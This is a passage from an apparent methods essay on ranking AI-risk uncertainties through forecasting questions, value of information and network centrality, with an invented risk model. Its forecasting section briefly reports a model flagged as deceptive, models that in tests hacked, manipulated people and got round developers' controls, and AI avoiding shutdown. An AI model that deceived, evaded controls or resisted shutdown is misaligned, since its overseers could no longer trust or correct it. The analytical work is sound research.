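The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the interviews. The team chose most of the 13 questions because the same superforecasters, or colleagues standing in for the experts, had rated them highly in the first round. It chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity, and people often forecast a question because they care about the answer itself. The result is good evidence that people who look for informative questions can find better ones than a popularity ranking, but weaker evidence that hour-long interviews are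 the best way to find them.

The table gives average scores for some of the questions. The team added the first question in a later survey, which the experts did not take.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response barely reduces the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
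| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading developer's AI system behaves deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
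| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI arms race has no clear winner | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |

The superforecasters mostly favoured questions about visible harm, while the experts gave their two highest scores to questions about alignment. If no aligned, capable system existed, the experts would become more worried, by an average factor of 1.5. The superforecasters would on average become less worried, perhaps because they would infer that nobody had built a highly capable system.

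Both groups gave the arms race question a nearly 40% chance of resolving yes, but a yes would barely change the average forecaster's estimate. This is surprising because scenario writers keep choosing racing as a factor, although the question's wording may explain some of it. The question covers government and private spending, research collaboration and whether one country or company dominates, but not whether developers cut safety testing to get ahead, which is how racing is supposed to cause harm.

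### Which questions have answers now

The deception question resolves as yes if, for example, a leading developer reports that its own state-of-the-art system behaved deceptively. OpenAI already met this condition in September 2024, when it reported that a monitor had flagged about 0.8% of the answers from its o1-preview model as deceptive.

The question about disabling a power-seeking system is nearly settled. The behaviours that count include hacking, manipulating people and getting round developers' controls, and leading models have done all of these in tests. The question still requires a developer to try to disable a system that has behaved this way and cost at least $5 million to build. Leading AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the revenue question requires, but that question covers every two-year period up to 2030 and relies on figures from particular market research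 firms.

The most informative platform question, with a score of 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that goal, so the answer will almost certainly be no. The superforecasters' two top-ranked questions are still open.

The superforecasters gave a 32% chance that the deception question would resolve yes, and said that a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2 on average. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again after the 2030 questions resolve, which would test the method by showing whether they update as they said they would.

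A forecaster could reasonably refuse to update if the event that satisfied the question's wording was milder than the one they had imagined. The question about shutting people out has the same weakness. It would resolve yes if AI systems kept more than 10% of a country's people from using some legal part of the internet for three months. A badly designed age check could meet that condition, but it would be weak evidence about extinction risk.

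### What moves one person and what divides two

The answer to a question can change one forecaster's estimate a lot without, on average, narrowing the disagreement between two forecasters. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20%, Bob puts it at 1%, and both give some event a 50% chance. Ann would move to 30% if the event happened and 10% if it didn't, and Bob would move to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them is now 19 points and would become 28.5 or 9.5. Those average 19, so neither should expect the disagreement to shrink, even though Ann would move ten points either way.

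A question can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts only if they give different probabilities of a yes. Suppose Ann gives a different event an 80% chance, and would move to 22% if it happened and 12% if it didn't. Bob gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. Either answer will surprise one of them, and the gap will fall to 16.5 or 11.5 points. Ann expects to move by only 3.2 points, but this question is better for settling their argument.

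Rosenberg and colleagues call this second quantity "value of discrimination". In 2023 they recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI, and measured it during an eight-week collaboration between them. The concerned group consisted of 11 domain experts, and the sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts. Participants forecast the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

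By the end, the median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so not all of this small convergence was due to the discussion.

One of the strongest questions resolving by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were not persuaded by theoretical arguments for such dangers, but a real demonstration would change their minds. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

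Most of the other leading questions mattered to only one side. The concerned group's top questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities had little effect on either group's views. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have noticed new evidence, but if everyone waits for everyone else, the group will be slow to change its view.

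Much of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after 2030. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, 40% in the concerned group and 30% among sceptics. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and put less trust in arguments with many steps.

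*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of persuasion in an earlier tournament, where four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. Failure to persuade isn't unusual in other fields either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who answered said an adversarial collaboration had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

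### When an answer is worth having

Knowing what would change people's minds is useful for understanding a dispute, but a government also needs to know whether an answer would change what it does. Information value measures this. Let a be an action, u(a) how good its result is, and X the answer to a question. Then

V(X) = E[maxₐ E(u(a) | X)] − maxₐ E(u(a))

The first term is the average result if the government learns the answer and then picks the best action. The second is the result of the best action it could pick today. The difference can't be negative, because the government can always ignore what it has learned.

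Suppose that loss of control in the racing example would cause 100 units of damage and that a precaution costing 10 units would eliminate the risk. The government should buy the precaution today, since the expected damage without it is 13 units. If the government could first learn whether developers will race, it would buy the precaution only if they will, which has a 40% probability, and otherwise accept expected damage of 5 units. Its average cost would fall from 10 units to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so learning whether developers will race is worth 3 units.

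If the precaution costs 4 or 30 units, the answer is worth nothing because it would not change the government's choice. The answer is worth the most, 4.8 units, when the precaution costs 13 units and the government is undecided.

When the choice is between accepting a risk and paying to eliminate it, the answer to a question is worth at most half the expected belief change multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe. A question that would hardly change the estimate therefore can't be worth much unless that cost is enormous. Forecasters can use expected belief change to discard weak questions, but they need to know which decision the answers will inform before they rank the strong ones.

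Straub and colleagues describe a real case in which resolving uncertainty about a risk had no value for the decision. Switzerland had three candidate sites for burying nuclear waste, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. How fast the rock is rising accounted for a large share of the variance in that probability at every site. But faster uplift raised the probability at all three, and Nördlich Lägern remained the safest site throughout. Learning the uplift rate would not change the choice, so its information value was zero, as was that of every other uncertain input to the model.

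AI policy may contain similar cases. If faster progress makes every available policy riskier but leaves the same one safest, a better forecast of progress won't help policymakers choose among them. It could still help with other decisions, such as how much to spend in total. One participant in the adversarial collaboration thought the dispute over catastrophe was such a case, because a 1% chance of most of humanity dying would justify the same response as a 25% chance.

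The value of information about an uncertain input can also change when nothing about the input has changed. Straub and colleagues studied a proposed flood basin on the Danube that would cost €41.8 million and was expected to prevent slightly more than that in damage. Learning the size of the indirect damage from floods was worth up to €215,000, because a low figure could make the basin a bad investment. Halving the discount rate from 2% to 1% gave future benefits more weight and left the first-order Sobol index for indirect damage unchanged. But the basin became such a clear choice that learning the size of the indirect damage was worth practically nothing.

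In an invented example with three flood defences of different strengths, the most valuable thing to learn was the strength of the cheapest one, which the analysis had rejected. Learning this was worth €459,000, because the buyer could switch to that defence and save money if it proved strong enough. Learning the strength of the chosen defence was worth €81,000. By the same reasoning, a government that plans to restrict advanced AI might learn most from studying whether a milder policy would work.

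To calculate the value of information for AI policy, forecasters would have to estimate the risk under each policy as well as under each answer to a forecasting question. Williams, Righetti and colleagues moved in this direction by asking about a more specific danger, biological risk from language models, and about how well safeguards would work (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025).

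### How far to trust the rankings

The panels are so small that one person can decide a ranking. One superforecaster gave AI systems shutting people out only a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scores 25%, while the other seven average about 0.5%. One strong opinion also put the top-ranked question in first place. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions within either group's 2030 list or its later one.

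The researchers defend keeping such answers in the average because, in a panel of eight, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction among forecasters. The broader comparison with platform questions is also less fragile. Without the question about shutting people out, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third but would still be about six times the platform average. Among the later questions, the power-seeking question was also robust, scoring higher than the others in 87% of comparisons when the researchers repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers.

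Scores can also be unreliable when probabilities are very small, because few people can tell 0.1% from 0.2% by introspection. A superforecaster who would move from 0.1% to 0.2% after an event with a 30% chance gives that event a score of 2.4%, higher than the average for all but two of the questions. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. These are larger proportional changes than most of the questions were supposed to cause.

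Measuring change in percentage points would avoid exaggerating these differences, but the sceptics' forecasts would then have almost no effect on which questions rank as important. Reporting both measures seems better than choosing one. Even rough conditional forecasts also show how much new evidence would change a forecaster's mind, which a single probability does not. Lohn's two experts both put the risk at 25% but differ greatly in how much they know, so they would probably give very different answers about how far one good study could move them.

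Many forecasters also gave conditional probabilities that were inconsistent with their other answers. Someone who puts extinction at 1%, an event at 20%, and extinction given the event at 10% implies a 2% chance that both will happen, which is more than the 1% they gave for extinction overall. The survey software detected such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them. The revised answers are consistent but not necessarily accurate, and little research has examined how accurate conditional forecasts are, especially over several decades.

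Still, looking for contradictions can make people think harder. In the follow-up, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions and saw what overall risk their answers implied. Their average risk estimate would rise to 10.7 times its previous level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. An analyst could not calculate these figures from separate ratings of each question, because the events may be signs of the same danger.

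Consistent answers may still be poor guides to policy because the researchers did not ask whether one event caused another. A disaster caused by AI might show that the technology is more dangerous than people thought, and also frighten governments into controlling it. The forecaster's estimate combines both effects. Combining them doesn't matter if the aim is only to choose warning signs to watch.

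The preference for questions that resolve soon may also exclude the most important ones. The experts' average score was 0.63% for the 2030 questions and 5.9% for those resolving from 2040 to 2070, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). The adversarial collaboration focused on questions resolving by 2030, which left most of the gap unexplained. A reader who saw only those questions might underestimate how much long-run alignment matters to the people who worry about it most.

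Some of this bias is worth accepting for a practical reason, because an answer that arrives in 2070 can't improve a decision made in 2027, however much it would have changed anyone's mind. For a government choosing now, weak evidence next year may be more useful than decisive evidence after the systems are already in use.

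## Does a central position show causal importance?

Risk models and conditional forecasts both need many numbers. An analyst who has only a diagram of which uncertainties affect which can still use a centrality measure to rank the uncertainties by their position in the diagram. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) describes more than 400 of these measures. Shvydun says that none captures importance in general, because a variable's importance depends on both the network and the process running on it.

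Nobody can check a centrality ranking of AI uncertainties against their true effects, because those effects are unknown. Researchers in other fields have run such checks on simulated systems, psychiatric symptoms and epidemics, and the results varied widely.

### Four ways to measure position

In an invented chain, chip supply affects AI capability, capability affects racing, racing affects safety testing, and testing affects whether people lose control of AI.

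Degree is the number of links a variable has. Closeness is one divided by the sum of its distances, counted in links, to all the other variables. Betweenness counts the pairs of other variables whose shortest connecting route passes through it. Eigenvector centrality gives a variable more credit for links to variables that are themselves central:

cᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

Here cᵢ is the variable's score, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to variable j, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths.

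| Measure | Chips | Capability | Racing | Testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closeness | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Eigenvector (highest = 1) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Chips affect everything else in the chain and loss of control affects nothing, yet they score the same on every measure because these versions of the measures ignore the direction of the links. Racing scores well because it is in the middle of the chain.

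### A test on systems with known causes

Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, tested whether centrality could identify the most influential variables in simulated systems. They generated random causal networks of 10 to 50 variables, with no feedback loops. Some networks had links placed at random, others had tight clusters joined by short routes, a few heavily connected hubs, or links mainly between variables close together in space. Each variable's value was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about three-quarters of the effects were positive.

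They then used 5,000 observations from each system to estimate an undirected network, as a researcher with only the data might do. Two variables are linked in this network if they are still correlated after accounting for all the others. Dablander and Hinne calculated the four centrality measures on it, along with strength, which adds up the sizes of a variable's links instead of counting them.

The study measured a variable's true influence by cutting every arrow leaving it in the original causal network and calculating the KL divergence between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. It also tried a simpler measure, which raises the variable by one unit and adds up the resulting changes in the variables it acts on directly. Both measures gave the same overall results.

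They repeated this 500 times for each combination of network type, size and density. The average rank correlation between centrality and causal influence was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, and the middle 80% of results ranged from about −0.1 to 0.7. In networks of 30 or more variables, the correlation fell as the links became denser and eventually turned negative. In most settings, picking the most central variable was no better than a random guess at finding the most influential one.

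Eigenvector centrality was the exception. Its correlation with causal influence was positive throughout and grew stronger in large, dense networks.

The other measures failed partly because the estimated network adds links between causes that share an effect. Suppose racing and secrecy are independent, and the number of accidents equals racing plus secrecy plus noise, all with equal variance. Among cases with the same number of accidents, more racing implies less secrecy, so the estimated network links the two. The partial correlations are 0.71 between accidents and each cause, and −0.5 between the causes. Accidents therefore rank first, with a strength of 1.41 against 1.21 for each cause, even though they are the only variable that doesn't affect any other.

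Dablander and Hinne suggest that eigenvector centrality does better because the extra links raise the scores of variables near the end of the causal order, which in turn raises the scores of the variables that influence them. But it can still fail, as in the accident example, where it also ranks accidents first. It also lost its steep positive trend when Dablander and Hinne drew the weights around zero, so that positive and negative effects were equally common. They consider that setting less realistic, but it may suit AI scenarios, where effects can be negative, as when regulation restrains a race or a race undermines regulation.

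### Does the exception help MICMAC?

Dablander and Hinne's result offers only limited support for MICMAC's settled ranking. The result is relevant because that ranking solves the same equation as eigenvector centrality. But expert matrices differ from the simulated networks, and some of those differences strengthen the support while others weaken it.

Because experts draw the arrows themselves, the matrix keeps the direction of each influence and doesn't link two causes merely because they share an effect. Even the simple row total, which Tripathi and colleagues describe as a weighted count of outgoing links, could then work well. If the experts' scores were true effect sizes, the row total would be close to the simpler measure of causal influence that Dablander and Hinne used. The poor results they found for degree and strength therefore don't discredit row totals, whose accuracy depends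 mainly on whether the experts' scores are right.

However, eigenvector centrality did well on networks whose causal arrows formed no loops, and MICMAC has no settled ranking for such networks. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, avoids this problem by adding a weak link between every pair of variables. But *Indirect Influences* (Díaz, 2009) shows that PageRank gives the first variable in a chain of three a dependence score of 0.17, although nothing acts on it.

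There is a better argument for MICMAC. Klemm (2010), in *A measure of individual role in collective dynamics*, shows that an eigenvector can measure a variable's real influence if the matrix describes how the system changes over time as well as which variables are linked. Suppose that a score of 3 meant that raising one variable by one unit raises another by three units a month later. The changes would then follow

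x(t + 1) = Aᵀx(t)

where x(t) lists the changes in all the variables after t months and Aᵀ is the influence matrix with its rows and columns swapped. A variable's row total in the fourth power of A would be exactly the combined change in all the variables four months after someone raised it by one unit.

In that case MICMAC would measure a real quantity. But its grades only mean "weak", "average" and "strong", and some links take effect in days while others take decades. *Multidimensional dynamical centrality from Green functions in complex networks* (2026) argues that, in general, a node's structural position does not by itself determine its importance once effects spread through the network. It cites intervention studies in particular physical systems where static features predicted importance poorly.

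### Diagrams drawn by experts

Causal loop diagrams resemble influence matrices more closely than Dablander and Hinne's estimated networks do. In these diagrams, experts draw arrows between variables and mark each effect as positive or negative. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that used centrality in such diagrams to choose where to intervene, 22 of them published since 2021. Some of the papers used the results to recommend policies.

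Crielaard and colleagues tested this practice on a diagram of how social norms and individual behaviour affect body weight. They made four other versions that a reasonable modeller might have drawn. One added intermediate steps, one added both steps and parameters, one merged two loops, and one removed a variable that was only the difference between two others. Removing that variable would not change any simulation's results.

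Betweenness rankings differed across versions, whether or not the calculation used the arrows' direction. In the original diagram, the group's norm ranked above individual body mass index, but adding intermediate steps reversed their order. A policymaker might therefore fund a community campaign based on the first diagram but individual diet support based on the second. Directed closeness was more stable. Among the variables common to all five versions, the same one ranked first in four of them, though Crielaard and colleagues think this may be a coincidence.

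Like MICMAC's scores, these measures ignore signs, and Crielaard and colleagues point out that they also cannot represent an effect that depends on a third variable. For example, fewer cars may lead to more cycling only where the streets are suitable for it. An analyst looking for influential variables also has to adapt the closeness function in NetworkX, a popular Python package, because it measures how easily other variables reach the chosen one.

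### Central symptoms and treatment

In psychiatry, some researchers think of a disorder as a network of symptoms that cause one another. Poor sleep, for example, may harm concentration and make someone irritable. If central symptoms have the most influence, treating them should relieve the others. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* (Spiller, Levi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence for this idea.

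The hypothesis assumes that symptoms differ only in their position in the network, although clinicians would not treat insomnia and suicidality as interchangeable. It also assumes the network includes every important cause. Most studies compare patients at a single time, so they must also assume that differences between patients show how symptoms affect one another within one patient over time.

Earlier tests had mixed results. Robinaugh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between a symptom's strength and how closely its changes followed those of other symptoms, but their 195 participants were bereaved people, not patients in a treatment study. Rodebaugh and colleagues found a similar relationship in 244 patients treated for social anxiety, but it did not appear on three other measures of the same disorder.

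Spiller and colleagues then studied 710 male Israeli veterans before and after treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. For each of 17 symptoms, they calculated how closely its change during treatment matched the change in all the others. They checked whether this match was closer for symptoms that had been central before treatment. The table gives the correlations based on clinicians' ratings.

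| Measured before treatment | All 17 symptoms | Without amnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Expected influence (strength that keeps positive and negative signs) | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Predictability (how well other symptoms explain this one) | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Average severity | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Expected influence was the only centrality measure with a statistically significant correlation, and that result depended on including amnesia, which was already known to behave differently from the other symptoms. Average severity, which can be calculated without a network, predicted the match better and still did so without amnesia. The patients' own ratings showed the same pattern.

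Central symptoms could still have a special influence despite these results. With only 17 symptoms, the study could easily miss a moderate correlation, and Spiller and colleagues estimate that detecting one reliably would take 64 symptoms. The treatments also didn't target central symptoms specifically. A therapy that helped every symptom at once would make them improve together even if none of them affected the others. When the review appeared, no study had compared treating central symptoms with treating less central ones.

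Later work has not settled the question. In *Centrality measures in psychological networks* (2024), Castro, Gysi and colleagues simulated removing symptoms one by one from the individual symptom networks of 40 people with depression or anxiety. When they removed the symptoms with the highest degree first, the network broke into as many as 2.3 additional pieces on average, compared with 0.95 for a random order and 0.88 for eigenvector centrality. Eigenvector centrality beat the random order only when they recalculated it after each removal. But we would expect removing the best-connected symptoms to break up a network, and a patient with a more fragmented network doesn't necessarily feel better. Castro and colleagues also cite initial evidence from Levinson and colleagues that choosing treatment targets by strength centrality in a patient's own network might improve treatment.

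### Why position predicts epidemics

Centrality does much better at predicting how far an infection will spread. In *Top influencers can be identified universally by combining classical centralities*, Bucur (2020) simulated epidemics starting from individual nodes in 60 real networks, including friendships, emails, computer links and transport. Bucur recorded how many others each node infected on average, then tested whether centrality could identify the top 1% to 20% of spreaders.

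The best single measure was neighbourhood size, which adds up the degrees of a node's neighbours. It identified 80% of the top spreaders on average, while PageRank identified 49%. No single measure worked well on every network. Bucur then trained a statistical classifier on seven measures, which raised the average recognition score to 0.92. On a separate score, where 1 means the chosen nodes spread the infection as far as the true top spreaders, the classifier averaged 0.995.

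These measures work because they roughly track the number of infections. If every link transmits the disease with probability β, a person with k contacts infects βk of them on average. The second round then infects about β² times the number of other people those contacts are linked to. Degree therefore approximates the size of the first round, and neighbourhood size helps predict the second. Combining measures adds information about whether the node is in a dense but isolated part of the network.

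Bucur trained the classifier on nodes from the same network, using spread values already known from simulations. Analysts of AI risk can't do the same, because they have no set of uncertainties with known effects from which to learn how to combine the measures.

### When one contact is not enough

A central position is a less reliable sign of causal importance when people need encouragement from several contacts before they change. Tschofenig and Guilbeault studied these "complex contagions", which can include risky behaviours, costly technologies and new social norms, in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025). They simulated many possible starting points and traced the earlier adoptions that led to each person's decision. They defined a person's causal importance as the number of these histories in which that person appears.

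When people adopted only after a certain fraction of their contacts had, raising that fraction shifted importance per contact from hubs towards the edges of the network. At a threshold of 20%, someone with 10 contacts needs about two of them to adopt first, while someone with 100 needs about 20. Hubs are therefore hard to persuade, while people in tight groups at the edge can reinforce one another. The shift did not occur when everyone needed the same number of adopters. In school friendship networks, it faded at thresholds of 20% or more because adoption barely spread.

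This result is per contact, so a hub may still appear in more histories in total. But it shows that changing the rule for passing on an effect can change the ranking, even if the diagram stays the same.

### When position is a fair guide

These studies suggest that centrality is a reasonable proxy for causal importance when the links are similar in kind and strength, an effect can pass along a single link, and the outcome is how much of the network the effect reaches. Bucur's epidemics meet all three conditions. The analyst also needs a fairly accurate map of the links.

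AI uncertainties mostly do not meet the first condition. Capability affects racing through competition, while a treaty affects it through legal and diplomatic pressure, and one effect may be far stronger. Some effects promote racing and others restrain it. Experts can add strengths and signs to a diagram, but then the ranking depends on those judgements more than on an uncertainty's position.

An infection also stays the same as it spreads, whereas one AI development can lead to effects of different kinds. A shortage of chips might slow progress in AI capabilities, which might reduce public alarm and delay regulation. Some causes may have an effect only in combination. For example, a government might regulate AI only if a serious accident happens and voters are also worried. A diagram with separate arrows from accidents and public worry to regulation would then overstate what either could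 do alone.

The main problem is that a central position reflects a factor's effects on everything it links to, not just on the outcome of interest. Suppose capability has ten links of strength 0.2, one of them to loss of control, while the quality of containment has a single link of strength 0.6, also to loss of control. If there are no other effects, capability has more than three times the total reach (a summed link strength of 2.0 against 0.6), but containment has three times the effect on loss of control. Total reach is the right measure for a scenario writer who wants to know which assumption, if changed, would require the most changes elsewhere in the story. A government trying to prevent one particular catastrophe needs to compare the factors' effects on that catastrophe instead.

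Centrality could be more useful for studying whose safety practices AI developers copy, in a network where every node is an organisation. But a company might adopt a costly practice only after several competitors have, so counting each company's links might not identify the best one to start with.

The survey network of AI conditions that used betweenness was further from meeting these conditions, since its links represented correlated opinions instead of causes.

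### One variable or three

Even if all the links were accurate, the ranking would depend on how finely the analyst divided the variables. In *Node-weighted measures for complex networks* (2011), Heitzig, Donges and colleagues describe a brain region whose betweenness depends heavily on whether researchers enter it as one node or as separate left and right halves. They also found that in a climate network built on a grid of latitude and longitude, places near the poles falsely appeared to have unusually many connections because grid points crowd together there.

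Splitting a variable can also reverse a MICMAC ranking. In the earlier four-variable example, chips scored about 10% higher than capability. Suppose the group replaces "regulation" with "safety law", "liability law" and "export law", and gives each the same scores that regulation had. The largest eigenvalue rises from 2.73 to 3.65, and chips' final score falls from 1.10 to 0.82 times capability's. Capability now ranks first, although the group's judgments about chips, capability and the effects of regulation are the same as before.

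Extra detail can move the centre of a diagram in the same way. Racing had the highest betweenness in the five-variable chain at the start of this section. If a hardware specialist adds "chip exports" and "computing power" between chips and capability, capability moves to the middle and ranks first, with a betweenness of 9 to racing's 8. A group that knows one subject well can easily do this by accident, because its members will think of more variables related to it.

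Heitzig and colleagues correct the problem by weighting each node according to how much of the real system it represents, such as the area around a grid point or the volume of a brain region. They designed the method for networks whose links show similarity or closeness, but the idea also works in the MICMAC example. Counting each of the three laws as a third of a variable puts chips back in first place and restores the original scores.

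The weights are hard to choose. A grid point covers a measurable area, but "regulation" has no natural size, and a group that started with three separate laws would have no reason to give each a third of the weight. A more practical check is to merge and split variables without changing their meaning and see whether the same variable still ranks first.

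## One small AI risk model ranked in several ways

In a small model with known effects, an analyst can check each ranking method against the right answer. The model in this section is invented, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real AI risk. Four uncertainties affect whether a catastrophe happens:

- Developers race each other with a probability of 50%.
- Takeoff is fast with a probability of 55% if they race and 45% if they don't.
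- People deploy AI autonomously, letting it act without permission, with a probability of 75% if developers race and 65% if they don't.
- Alignment works with a probability of 50%, whatever happens to the other three.

Racing also affects how openly developers release their models and how much they keep secret, but neither affects catastrophe in this risk model. Once we know whether developers race, takeoff and deployment are independent.

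If alignment works or nobody deploys AI autonomously, the risk of catastrophe is zero. Otherwise it is 60% with a fast takeoff and 30% without one. The overall risk is 17.4% if developers race and 14.1% if they don't, for an average of 15.8%.

In this "weak-racing" version, a race raises the chances of fast takeoff and of autonomous deployment by only 10 points each. A "strong-racing" version has the same arrows, but a race raises the chance of fast takeoff from 5% to 95% and of autonomous deployment from 45% to 95%. The overall probabilities of fast takeoff and autonomous deployment remain 50% and 70%. In the strong-racing version, the risk is 27.8% with a race and 7.1% without one.

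Suppose experts also fill in an influence matrix for the weak-racing version, using scores from 0 to 3. They score racing's effect on takeoff and deployment at 1 each, and its effect on open release and secrecy at 2 each. They score takeoff's effect on catastrophe at 2, and the effects of deployment and alignment on catastrophe at 3 each.

Finally, a government can buy a safeguard that halves the risk. A catastrophe would cost 100 units and the safeguard costs 5, so it is worth buying whenever the risk is above 10%.

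| Measure | Alignment | Deployment | Takeoff | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing links | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| DEMATEL row total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| DEMATEL, catastrophe column only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| **Weak racing** | | | | |
| Effect of setting the variable (points of risk) | 31.6 | 22.5 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| First-order share of the variance of risk | 46.0% | 19.7% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
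| Information value, safeguard costs 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Information value, safeguard costs 5.5 | 2.75 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0 |
| **Strong racing** | | | | |
| DEMATEL, catastrophe column only, with higher scores for racing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Effect of setting the variable (points of risk) | 34.9 | 22.5 | 10.5 | 20.7 |
| First-order share of the variance of risk | 47.9% | 20.5% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
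| Information value, safeguard costs 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

### Why racing leads the influence rankings

Racing has the most links and the highest DEMATEL row total, but in the weak-racing version it has the smallest effect on risk. DEMATEL divides the original matrix by its largest row total, which is 6 here. Racing's total is 1.14, made up of 0.67 for its influence on open release and secrecy, 0.33 for its direct influence on takeoff and deployment, and only 0.14 for its influence on catastrophe.

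Changing the divisor doesn't help, because racing still leads. The variant in *Success factors of health promotion* divides by the largest column total, which is 8 here, and gives racing 0.83, alignment and deployment 0.375 each, and takeoff 0.25. MICMAC gives no settled ranking because the diagram has no loops.

Other scores from the same matrix produce different mistakes. *Blockchain Technology Adoption in Food Bank Supply Chains* (2025) interprets DEMATEL's "prominence", the row total plus the column total, as a factor's importance. In this model, catastrophe itself has the highest prominence, at 1.47. Among the other four variables, racing scores 1.14 and deployment 0.67, while alignment and takeoff tie for last at 0.50.

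Multiplying each variable's influence by its dependence gives 3 for deployment, 2 for takeoff, and 0 for both racing and alignment, because nothing acts on those two. Tripathi and colleagues call variables with a low product "inert" and say managers shouldn't focus on them. In this model, a government that followed that advice would ignore alignment, the variable with the largest effect on risk.

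A robustness check might not reveal any of this. *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* tested a DEMATEL analysis by slightly changing the matrix and found that the main factors stayed in the same cause and effect groups. Racing would pass a similar test here, since its row total is more than twice that of any other factor. Such a test can show that a ranking doesn't depend on one expert's exact score, but not that the ranking is related to catastrophe.

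### Reading only the catastrophe column

A simple fix is to keep the DEMATEL calculation but use only the catastrophe column of the total matrix. Alignment and deployment then each score 0.50, takeoff 0.33 and racing 0.14. Racing moves from first to last, which is correct for the weak-racing version.

There is a good mathematical reason to read the matrix this way. In a linear causal model, the total effect of one variable on another is the direct effect plus the effects along all the indirect paths. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) defines the effect along a path as the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Tanaka, Yagishita and Miyakawa (2011), in *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models*, give the matrix of all these total effects as

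total effects = (I − A)⁻¹A

where A contains the direct effects and I is the identity matrix. DEMATEL's total matrix has the same form. If its entries were real effect sizes, the catastrophe column would show how much each variable changes the risk.

We can check this because we know the real effects. Racing raises the chance of fast takeoff by 10 points, and a fast takeoff raises the risk by 10.5 points on average, so that path contributes 0.10 × 10.5 = 1.05 points. The path through deployment contributes 0.10 × 22.5 = 2.25 points. Together they make 3.3 points, the effect in the table.

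The experts' scores are less precise. The experts rated alignment and deployment equally, although alignment has a larger effect. The scale stops at 3, so experts who consider both effects strong cannot separate them.

Guaranteeing alignment and preventing all autonomous deployment would each cut the risk from 15.8% to zero. Alignment has the larger effect in the table because the table shows the difference in risk between a factor's two states, and the risk is 31.6% if alignment fails but 22.5% if deployment is certain. Preventing a fast takeoff would cut the risk by 5.3 percentage points, and preventing a race would cut it by about 1.7.

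### The same arrows with stronger racing

In the strong-racing version, racing's effect on risk rises from 3.3 to 20.7 points, almost twice takeoff's, but every variable still has the same number of links. Any ranking based only on the arrows, such as a count of links, puts racing and takeoff in the same order in both versions, so it must be wrong in at least one.

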